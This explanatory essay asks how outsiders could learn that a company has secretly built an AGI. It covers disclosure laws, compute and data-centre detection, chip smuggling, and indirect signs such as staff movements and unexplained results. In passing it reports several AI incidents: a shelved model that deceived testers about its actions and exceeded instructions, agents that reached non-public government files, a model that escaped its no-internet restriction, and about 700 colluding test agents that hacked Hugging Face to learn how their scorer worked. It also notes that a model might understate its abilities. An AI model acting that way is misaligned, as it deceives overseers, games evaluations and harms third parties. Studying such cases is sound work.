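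Kokotajlo objects that a secret project would leave a few dozen people to judge whether the AI was trustworthy, and that a similarly small group could use it to gain power over everyone else. He used to think openness would make rivals race harder, but he now thinks they will race as hard as they can anyway, and that Chinese intelligence will find out whatever the American public knows. He wants companies to publish how well their internal models perform once those models pass agreed scores, and to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to any model still in use internally, while keeping the weights from terrorists.

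### How long is the gap?

Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically announce a frontier capability about three to nine months after they first have it internally. He cites no data, but the dates of a few cases are public.

| Model | Inside the company | Announced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model said to match ChatGPT | May 2022 | March 2023, as Claude | About 10 months |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 2022 | March 2023 | 6 months |
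| OpenAI's Voice Engine, which imitates voices | Late 2022 | Early 2024 | Over a year |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Not disclosed | September 2026, when OpenAI shelved it | Unknown |

Stix and colleagues collected the 2022 examples. The two OpenAI dates come from the company itself, but the Anthropic date is the weakest because it comes from an employee's remark to a journalist. OpenAI ended Anthropic's lead early by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave the public a model of about the same ability six months after Anthropic reportedly had one.

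The only recent gap that outsiders can measure is much shorter. *Overview*, a wiki about the Mythos Preview system card, dates the card to 7 April, 42 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model. The gap is at least that long, because Anthropic had already seen signs during training that the model would be very capable. The general public could not use a comparable model until Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 105 days after staff got Mythos Preview.

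A reasonable guess is therefore that the public waits three to nine months to use a new capability, though companies may announce it sooner. The evidence for both is thin. The table also leaves out models that companies never mentioned, which matter most here.

GPT-6.1 Astra falls somewhere between a released model and a hidden one. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it over safety concerns. In internal tests, it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond its instructions without checking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). A model could presumably miss that bar and still be useful inside the company. OpenAI plans to train Astra further for later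 versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

OpenAI discloses that it has better models than it sells, but not when it got them. On 1 September it said that Astra, then unreleased, was significantly more capable than its best public model (CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards on internal use but does not give the date that use began. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in November the company called GPT-6.2 Astra its "first externally released model" to reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement. That wording is consistent with an earlier internal model having also reached the threshold, though OpenAI may just have been choosing its words carefully.

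### What does a company have to disclose?

Several laws and promises could bring a hidden model to light. Most of them work best when the company is about to release something.

| Arrangement | Does it cover a model used only inside? | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by US and British institutes | Only if the company offers the model | Officials |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for catastrophic risks | State officials, in confidence |
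| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, for catastrophic risks | State officials, in confidence |
| EU AI Act | Probably, if the company uses it in the EU | EU officials, in outline |
| SB 53's whistleblower protection | Yes, but only for some safety staff | Authorities or the company's managers |
| Stock-market rules | Only if silence makes another statement misleading | Investors |
| Embedded evaluators | In principle | The evaluators |

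Government testers have seen some models before the public did. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups that included government organisations, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra. But companies take part voluntarily, and testing is usually a step towards release. A company that never planned to release a model would have no natural moment to invite testers.

Under SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use every three months. The state may pass such reports to the federal government. State officials see the company's summary but not the test results behind it, and Kwon and Casper point out that the officials have no independent way to check it. Some of the law's duties also depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively",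 a term the law doesn't define.

These summaries cover danger rather than ability, which is a bigger weakness for anyone looking for an AGI. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than its earlier models but that catastrophic risk remained low. A company could honestly write the same about an AGI. Internal models can also change daily, and the company decides which changes are large enough to report before the next summary. If a model became an AGI just after one summary, officials might hear nothing for three months.

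New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same rules, for models with some connection to the state. It also requires developers to register, so officials will at least know which companies to watch. That adds little in the case of OpenAI or Anthropic, because officials already know about those companies and registration doesn't provide a list of the models inside them.

The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and its research exemption probably doesn't extend to AI that speeds up commercial development, though no court has tested this. The accompanying code of practice requires a developer to write a detailed report on a model when placing it on the market. For a purely internal model, officials would mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents. An American company that used its AGI only in California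 might fall outside the Act.

A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Energy Department demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but officials would have to know what to ask for. The bill's ban on deployment without compliance applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper think a company could break such a law with an internal model for years before anyone noticed, unless an employee spoke up.

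California's protections for employees who speak up cover only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer must give them an anonymous way to report concerns and update them monthly on what it has done in response. An engineer who noticed that the new model could do everyone's job would probably not qualify. General whistleblower laws tend to protect people who report lawbreaking, and having an AGI isn't illegal. New York's act has no whistleblower protection.

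American companies have no general duty to announce important news as soon as they have it, even news that would matter to investors as obviously as an AGI. The Supreme Court wrote in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that silence is not misleading unless there is a duty to speak. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), it held that investors can sue over half-truths, but not pure silence, under the part of the main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements. A chief executive could therefore decline to say whether the company had AGI but couldn't safely deny it, and executives who bought shares while they knew about a secret AGI would be breaking insider-trading law. When a company sells new shares, its prospectus has to disclose more. Anthropic reportedly went through this in November 2026, so its lawyers would have had to consider what to say about any model far better than its products.

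The companies' pledge to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories is potentially the most useful of these arrangements, because it doesn't depend on a model being released. An evaluator working in the building would hear about a remarkable new model even without access to it. But the White House accord isn't legally enforceable, and a company that wanted to hide an AGI could limit what the evaluators saw or bind them to secrecy. By contrast, inspectors at American nuclear plants have a legal right to see monitoring data in real time.

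All of these arrangements assume that the company knows what it has, but a model might understate its abilities to its own developer.

### What Australia didn't know

An incident in 2026 gives a rough idea of how quickly a government learns what a company's AI is doing. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching Australian medical spending reached non-public files on the government's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days later.

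OpenAI didn't know for much of that time. According to Reporter.gr's *Νέο καμπανάκι για την ΤΝ*, OpenAI says that the agent was part of an internal evaluation and that the company discovered the access in August, while reviewing its models' unwanted behaviour. The company was therefore unaware for 44 to 74 days, depending on when in August it found out. It then took 10 to 40 days to tell the Australians.

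OpenAI told the Australian government by writing to a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The agency passed the matter to the national cyber security centre five days later, and the prime minister's office heard only the following weekend (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on 23 September. He told Sam Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it notified the government unacceptable.

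OpenAI and Albanese disagree about how serious the access was. OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking in late September. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) points out that the portal exists to give anyone anonymous access to health statistics. Neither side has found evidence that the agent opened patients' records.

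This is good evidence that a government can fail to notice an AI agent on its own computers, but weaker evidence that a government could miss an AGI. The agent did something that required little ability, Australia has no authority over OpenAI's laboratories, and American agencies watch the company more closely than Australian ones do. California's reporting rules probably wouldn't have helped, because they concern incidents with catastrophic potential and a report would have gone to California's government rather than Australia's.

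The case also suggests that outsiders could discover a hidden model through the traces it leaves on other people's systems when it has internet access, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July. A company could avoid this by keeping its AGI offline, but the AGI might get around the restriction. On 20 September an OpenAI research model that was supposed to have no internet access did so and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software flagged this after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI disclosed the incident within five days, much faster than in the Medicare case. It also said that the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so the public learned of another unreleased model mainly because of the incident.

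### What would end the secrecy

Researchers change jobs often, and California's courts generally won't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. A researcher who moved couldn't lawfully take documents, but would still know which methods had worked. A rival could learn the secret this way while the public remained unaware. Leaks to journalists may also come too late to matter. The remark about Anthropic's 2022 model appeared in print in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown the public what such a model could do.

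Companies have a financial incentive to release their models, because they have enormous data centres to pay for and a model that nobody can buy earns nothing directly. A company could instead sell a weaker model and keep the AGI for its own research, and its customers might not notice for a while. Investors would be harder to satisfy, since they compare the company's products with those of its rivals. The company would be tempted to tell them privately about the better model, and then more people would know about it.

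Competition makes it expensive to sell a weaker model for long. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new Astra scored 5.5 points more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps. It scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released 75 days earlier. At that rate of improvement, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic's model was worth about 79 days:

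5.5 ÷ 5.2 × 75 days ≈ 79 days

This is a crude estimate from one test that OpenAI chose to report, and it compares only the models on sale. If the companies' internal models are about as close together, a rival would match a hidden AGI within a few months. The rival might hide its own AGI for the same reasons, but it could also announce it to win customers and investors. The public would then know that AGI existed, even if the first company to build it never disclosed it.

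## What would a hidden project's computers, electricity and spending reveal?

Training a hidden AGI would take chips, electricity to run them and money to pay for both. The amounts depend mainly on the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Nobody knows how much compute an AGI would need. A reasonable starting point is 5 × 10^26 operations, the largest training run that Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks the industry's chips and data centres, had estimated by September 2025.

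### From a training run to a power supply

Suppose that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and that the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

chips needed = 5 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 145,000

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the project needs about 200 megawatts (MW).

These figures roughly describe Nvidia's H100, the chip the industry uses as a standard unit of computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its theoretical peak is just under 2 × 10^15 operations a second at the 8-bit precision common in frontier training, so the calculation assumes that a fifth of that peak goes to useful work. The power figure is close to that of Scher and Thiergart (2025), who estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW. At that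 rate, the run would need 188 MW.

Other assumptions change the answer a great deal.

| Assumptions | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| Algorithms ten times more efficient | 14,500 | 20 MW |
| Run spread over a year | 40,000 | 55 MW |
| Both of these changes | 4,000 | 5.5 MW |
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.45 million | 2,000 MW |

A tenfold gain in efficiency would take about 27 months at the rate that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so chips two years newer than the H100 could do the original run on about 80 MW.

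But the calculation leaves out the experiments before a training run and the chips needed to run the finished AGI, so the project could easily be larger. Frontier training runs are also growing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100s, if the trend held.

The 200 MW project would cost about $6 billion, based on Epoch AI's cost model, which implies roughly $30 billion per gigawatt of total power. About two-thirds of that would pay for servers and networks. Electricity would cost far less, at $34 million for 100 days, assuming a price of $70 per megawatt-hour. A government could afford $6 billion, which is about 6% of the American intelligence budget. The four biggest technology companies plan to spend more than 100 times the project's cost in 2026.

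### Data centres from above

A large AI data centre looks different from a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI's analysts look for rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup diesel generators, and a substation. When they read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings on it because they had already identified an Amazon site in Indiana.

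The cooling equipment also lets them estimate a site's IT power, which is the electricity that the computers themselves use:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lights. The analysts estimate each unit's capacity by counting and measuring its fans, then comparing the result with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model estimated the towers' capacity at 210.5 MW, close to the figure of about 212 MW calculated from the water flow in a permit document.

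Few estimates are that good. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once estimated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another.

In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 MW. If that estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about 680 to 1,320 MW. The estimate is probably better than that because xAI has disclosed which chips it uses there and how many, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. Analysts can multiply the number of chips by the power each one needs, which is more reliable than counting fans. The owner of a secret site wouldn't disclose its chips.

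Other trackers don't always agree with Epoch AI. Epoch AI expects Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach one gigawatt, but the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth, according to *Data Centers 2026*. Since they disagree about the timing of one of the world's most famous data centres, neither is likely to notice a small change at an obscure one.

Thermal images, which Epoch AI sometimes gets from drones, help show whether a finished building is in use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) considers infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, because the chips give off so much heat. Many ordinary factories are hot too, so a warm roof is only a reason to look more closely.

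### Power lines, permits and building sites

An electricity company can look for a data centre among large customers whose demand hardly changes between day and night, but these also include cold stores and factories that never stop. Cryptocurrency mines resemble data centres even more closely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an official American count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, or 50 times what the hidden project would need. Outsiders would usually need the electricity company's cooperation to check. A government might also generate its own power, and Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce electricity in the low hundreds of megawatts.

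Permits are easier for the public to see, at least in the United States. Diesel generators pollute the air, so data centres normally need an air-quality permit, and the application may include the number of generators, the owner's name and even blueprints. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six sources, including permits and images, which gave totals between 139 and 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. The hypothetical run would therefore need less than one and a half of those buildings. Permits are less useful for finding a secret project abroad or on a military base, because many governments don't publish them.

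Large data centres take long enough to build that outsiders have time to notice them. The large sites on Epoch AI's map take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Free satellite images can show cleared land and new roofs, and analysts who learn about a project later can search old images for its start. The companies that supply its chillers and generators also know about it. But a big order for cooling equipment could equally be for an ordinary cloud data centre or a factory.

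A cooling tower is a weaker clue than it seems, because most buildings that have one would have nothing to do with AI. Koopmanschap and Barten report that only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. If every 10 MW data centre in a building of that size had one, the likelihood ratio would be 1 divided by 0.03, or about 33. But 3% of just one million ordinary buildings is 30,000, and they cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. The size of the equipment narrows the search much further, since a small building rarely needs an array of tall towers.

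### Counting the chips

Chips are easier to count than buildings because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, say analysts can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They attribute 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to small companies and unknown owners. They think further work could identify many of these owners and leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

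A million chips is nearly seven times what the hypothetical run needs, but they are probably not all in one place. Universities, start-ups and small cloud companies buy AI chips without telling Epoch AI, and their purchases would leave a similar gap to a secret project's.

Sales records can also give the wrong location. In early 2025, Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers in Singapore, but the chips it shipped there accounted for less than 1% of its revenue, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). An invoice would look the same whether the buyer was smuggling chips or just paying from one country for equipment it wanted in another.

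Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025. It counts in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the chips' performance. Indictments and press investigations alleged that smugglers had diverted nearly 300,000. The researchers then had to guess what share of all smuggling had been detected. They chose a range from 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, partly because authorities detect about that share of tax evasion. The true total would be ten times the known amount if investigators have found 10% of the smuggling, but only a quarter larger if they have found 80%.

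A separate estimate was based on the number of dealers selling banned chips in China and how much each one sold. Combining the two estimates gave 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even the low end is twice what the run needs. But many dealers sold a few dozen or a few hundred chips at a time to different customers, so the total is weak evidence of the size of any one project.

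Public records reveal only a small part of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data for restricted Nvidia chips passing through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. It found 50 shipments over three years, worth a total of about $13.4 million. The hidden project's servers would cost about 300 times as much.

### Megaspeed

One company imported enough hardware for a project of that size. According to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China*, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, emerged in 2023 from 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud firm with state investors. Megaspeed soon became one of Nvidia's largest customers in South-East Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to trade records cited by Bloomberg.

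Those imports contained at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, according to the Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes. Outsiders couldn't confirm the location of the other 50,000, more than a third of the total. Most were recent models, and Epoch AI estimates that they amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, three-quarters of what the hypothetical training run would need.

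Megaspeed also bought equipment worth many thousands of times the cash it held and didn't explain where the money came from, according to Thairath Online. The money could have come from customers who paid in advance or from a generous lender. Megaspeed rented much of its equipment to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips outside China. The 50,000 chips might have been in storage, on their way to a new site or in buildings that Nvidia hadn't checked.

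Officials noticed Megaspeed fairly early. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after spotting suspicious activity while looking for diverted chips. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and the next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Lau and colleagues, citing The New York Times, say Commerce's agents handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

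The case became famous partly because American officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive of being a Chinese spy, a claim China called groundless. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and prosecutors had not charged it. Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China* says the alleged diversion remained unproven.

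Customs records therefore revealed who had bought billions of dollars' worth of chips, but more than two years of investigation had not publicly established where all the chips were. This is partly because individual chips become much harder to trace once they are inside complete servers, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* explains. Nvidia now plans to make some overseas cloud companies verify the location of its chips. That should make chips sold in future easier to trace, but it won't cover chips from Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei.

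### Would anyone find a secret data centre?

Researchers have studied this question mainly because governments might agree to limit AI and would then want to detect violations. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is hiding them. Their threshold comes from a single test of a program that searches satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

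The researchers think nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The original run needs 145,000 chips, which is above this range, but algorithms ten times more efficient would reduce that to 14,500, near the bottom. A secret AGI project is therefore much more plausible if the people running it also have a large secret lead in algorithms. The researchers admit they know little about how well a determined owner could hide a site. Intelligence agencies may do better than researchers who rely on public information, though they have missed some secret weapons plants and found others.

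Several independent methods of detection are better than one. If satellite images, power records and informants each had a 50% chance of exposing a site, the chance that at least one of them would succeed is:

1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 87.5%

But the methods may fail together. A project on a military base with its own power supply and security-cleared staff might escape detection through both power records and informants.

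The calculation also assumes that inspectors know which kind of cheating to look for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that a cheat needs only one way to evade an agreement and will choose the one least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 90% of secret data centres but only 30% of secret training runs in declared data centres, a cheat would choose the secret training run and have about a 30% chance of being caught.

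The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's group, gives more optimistic numbers in Plan A, its proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Both countries would inspect each other's data centres and use chip makers' customer records to track down the rest. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, largely because most AI chips are already in a few huge data centres. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, say that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large sites that their owners could declare.

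Even at 98.5%, the countries would miss about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million chips, which is twice what the hypothetical run needs. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is so high because the scenario is set a few years from now, when there are far more chips. That figure doesn't account for the chance that somebody would find the project later. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

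No such deal exists at the end of 2026, so outsiders have less information. Epoch AI estimated in December that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. Suppose that a secret project in its own data centre was as likely to be in the database as any other computing power, and that analysts could identify the purpose of everything they had found. Finding no secret project would then be about 1.9 times as likely if none existed as if one did, a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 0.54. The real ratio is presumably lower, because a secret site would be harder to find than an ordinary one.

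### What is running inside?

All of these methods are much better at finding a data centre than at working out what its owner does with it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the site's IT power at 237 MW and its computing capacity at 199,000 H100-equivalents. At the rate assumed earlier, the site could finish the hypothetical run in 73 days. Epoch AI names Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks that answer "speculative".

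Renting makes this harder to work out. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the parties often keep the details secret. Governments can rent too. WireScreen, which studies Chinese corporate records, found a contract worth about $2.8 million under which the Chinese army's logistics force buys time on a commercial company's chips. The army sends its work to the data centre as computing jobs, so there is no military building to photograph or chip shipment to trace.

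A training run doesn't have to be in one place. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method that cut the data traffic between distant data centres during training about a hundredfold. If developers can train their largest models this way, several sites that each look too small for a frontier model could produce one together.

Wasil and colleagues think an inspector who could measure all the electricity entering a data centre could reasonably approximate how many operations its chips had performed. If the owner's declared work accounted for only half of those operations, the inspector would have good reason to ask about the rest. But the inspector couldn't tell from the electricity use whether the chips were training an AGI or answering customers' questions, and would still need access to the company's records or staff to find out.

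This limit matters most for the companies that people suspect. The 96 data centres in Epoch AI's *Data centers* have a total of 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, and a secret 200 MW training run would use little more than 1% of that. At a one-gigawatt site, the run would use less power than the usual error in Epoch AI's estimate for the site. A frontier developer could train an AGI with the chips and buildings it already has, and satellite images of its data centres would look the same.

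## What would its staff, publications and results reveal?

If a company could train an AGI in buildings everyone already knows about, outsiders would have to look for signs of it in what the company's staff do and what the system produces. Nearly all such signs also have an ordinary explanation, which is usually right.

### Researchers who stop publishing

Researchers may stop publishing because they have found something they aren't allowed to discuss. Flerov was able to guess that an atomic bomb was being developed because papers on one subject had stopped appearing in the journals while papers on others continued.

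AI companies often keep quiet for commercial reasons, even when they have no AGI to hide. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it didn't disclose the model's size or how it was trained. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers for six months to keep its lead over competitors.

A company may keep publishing on a subject while hiding its most important result, so watching for it to go quiet can fail. In July 2026 Anthropic described an attack that its Mythos Preview model had helped find on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and said it hoped to release other cryptography results soon. In November it published four more papers on cryptography. By then it had also found weaknesses in encryption that people use, and had told the US government about them but not the public.

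### People and guarded places

A secret project needs specialists, who have to leave their old jobs. Physicists leaving Princeton for Los Alamos in 1943 were told not to buy their train tickets in Princeton, where a run of tickets to New Mexico would look odd. Richard Feynman reasoned that everyone else would obey, so he bought his there. By his later account, the ticket clerk had noticed the crates of equipment that the physicists had been shipping to New Mexico for weeks, and wrongly concluded that they were all for Feynman.

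AI researchers move in groups too, usually for money. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited dozens of them from its competitors for a new superintelligence laboratory, reportedly offering some more than $100 million. Group departures are just as hard to interpret, because people who resign together may be alarmed by what they saw or may be starting a company. New security clearances are an even weaker sign, because the companies already supply classified networks and need cleared staff for that work.

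A guarded site is a better clue, but it doesn't reveal what is inside. Western intelligence agencies watched Iran dig tunnels at a military base near Qom for several years before the American, British and French leaders announced in September 2009 that it was a secret uranium enrichment plant. In 1998 American officials suspected something similar at Kumchang-ri in North Korea, but American inspectors who got in the next year found a large complex of empty tunnels.

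Companies also keep harmless projects secret. In 2013 reporters noticed a four-storey structure on a barge in San Francisco Bay and guessed that Google was building a floating data centre. People who worked on it had signed non-disclosure agreements. Google said it was considering using the barge to show visitors new technology.

### Changes in security or strategy

A company that has acquired something dangerous would probably guard it more closely. OpenAI had a real discovery to protect, and The Information reported that the company had walled off its cryptography research, according to HeadTopics' *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research*.

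But OpenAI had also tightened its security in 2025. The Financial Times reported that year that the company had introduced fingerprint scans and kept some of its technology on offline computers. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of copying its models, so fear of theft was enough to explain these measures.

Expensive changes of plan are harder to explain away. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their own older encryption several years from now, but they now plan to do it in the first half of 2027. An outsider who had seen the engineers start early would have had good reason to think the companies knew of a problem, though faster progress in quantum computing would have been the main alternative explanation.

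### Unexplained trading gains

People who know a secret may trade on it, and their trades can move prices. In 1954 Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, wanted to know which metal the United States was using in its hydrogen bombs. He compared the share prices of companies that produced the likely metals and correctly picked lithium. RAND withdrew his paper. When the economist Joseph Newhard repeated the analysis in 2014, he found that shares in Lithium Corporation of America had risen 48% within three weeks of a large bomb test in March 1954.

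The best-known false alarm followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Days earlier, investors had bought an unusual number of options that would pay out if United Airlines shares fell. The official commission on the attacks found that a single American investor with no connection to al-Qaeda had bought 95% of them on one day, as part of a strategy that also included buying shares in American Airlines.

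Something similar happened on a smaller scale on 30 November 2026. A false rumour that an AI company had broken a common form of encryption lifted shares in the security firm Palo Alto Networks by 10%. James Goetz, one of the firm's directors, filed to sell $19.3 million of stock a few hours before cryptographers debunked the rumour, according to Protos' *Palo Alto Networks director sells $19M amid AI cybersecurity panic*. Nobody has accused him of wrongdoing. His family trust had been selling shares all year, and the 10% rise alone would be enough to explain the sale.

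A company could also let a hidden AGI trade for it, but very high profits wouldn't prove that it had one. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund made about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to the journalist Gregory Zuckerman. Its staff achieved this with mathematics and ordinary computers. Competitors knew for decades that the fund had some remarkable method, but never learned what it was.

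### Results nobody can account for

The most direct sign of a hidden system is work that no known person or machine could have done. At the end of 2016 an anonymous player began beating the world's best Go professionals online, winning 60 games in about a week. On 4 January 2017 DeepMind admitted that the player was a new version of its program AlphaGo. Many people had already guessed, because no human could have won so consistently and few laboratories could have built such a program.

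In April 2024 an unexplained model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on a public website for comparing AI models. Some users guessed correctly that it came from OpenAI, but overestimated it, thinking it was GPT-5. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-4o and confirmed that it had been testing that model on the site.

### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026 an attacker broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

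The agents were being tested on their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks the main aim was to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

For four days the public therefore knew about the attack but not who was behind it, and apparently OpenAI didn't know either. A developer can't conceal a capability it hasn't noticed, so outsiders may occasionally see the evidence first. But the break-in alone would have been poor evidence of a new AI system, because human hackers break into technology companies too. The most unusual feature was that hundreds of agents had worked together, but outsiders learned the details only when investigators published them, more than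 six weeks after the attack began.

### 722 manuscripts without a model

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. The same model was behind the company's September claim of progress on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Many manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

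Outsiders could test these results without access to the model, because a proof that passes the check is valid whoever wrote it. The manuscripts therefore showed the minimum the model could do. They showed much less about how reliable it was, since a list of successes doesn't include the failed attempts. A model that solves 722 problems out of 1,000 is far more reliable than one that solves 722 out of a million. The proofs also don't show whether the model could run an office or manage a laboratory, which an AGI would have to do.

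Although OpenAI chose to publish and nothing leaked, the case gives an idea of how much a company could hold back. If OpenAI had kept the manuscripts secret, mathematicians would have had no way to know that somebody had solved the problems.

### The encryption findings

In late November 2026 people online claimed that an AI company, usually said to be Anthropic, had broken RSA, the public-key method that protects websites and online banking. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) traces part of the rumour to two experts. On Friday 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" was coming, though it would not endanger systems in use. On Sunday Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, linked to the website of a new panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography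 Incident Review Group (CIRG). He later said his post wasn't an announcement, but by then Elon Musk was spreading the RSA rumour.

On Monday the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had an advance copy of the main paper, said it had nothing to do with RSA. He posted a hash of the title, a code that doesn't reveal the title but lets anyone who has it confirm that it matches. Freedom Bunker's *Bitcoin Hit $58K On “AI Broke Encryption” Panic* (2026), a weak source, reports that another researcher produced the exact title within an hour. The title was long and technical, so the researcher had probably seen it or talked to someone who had.

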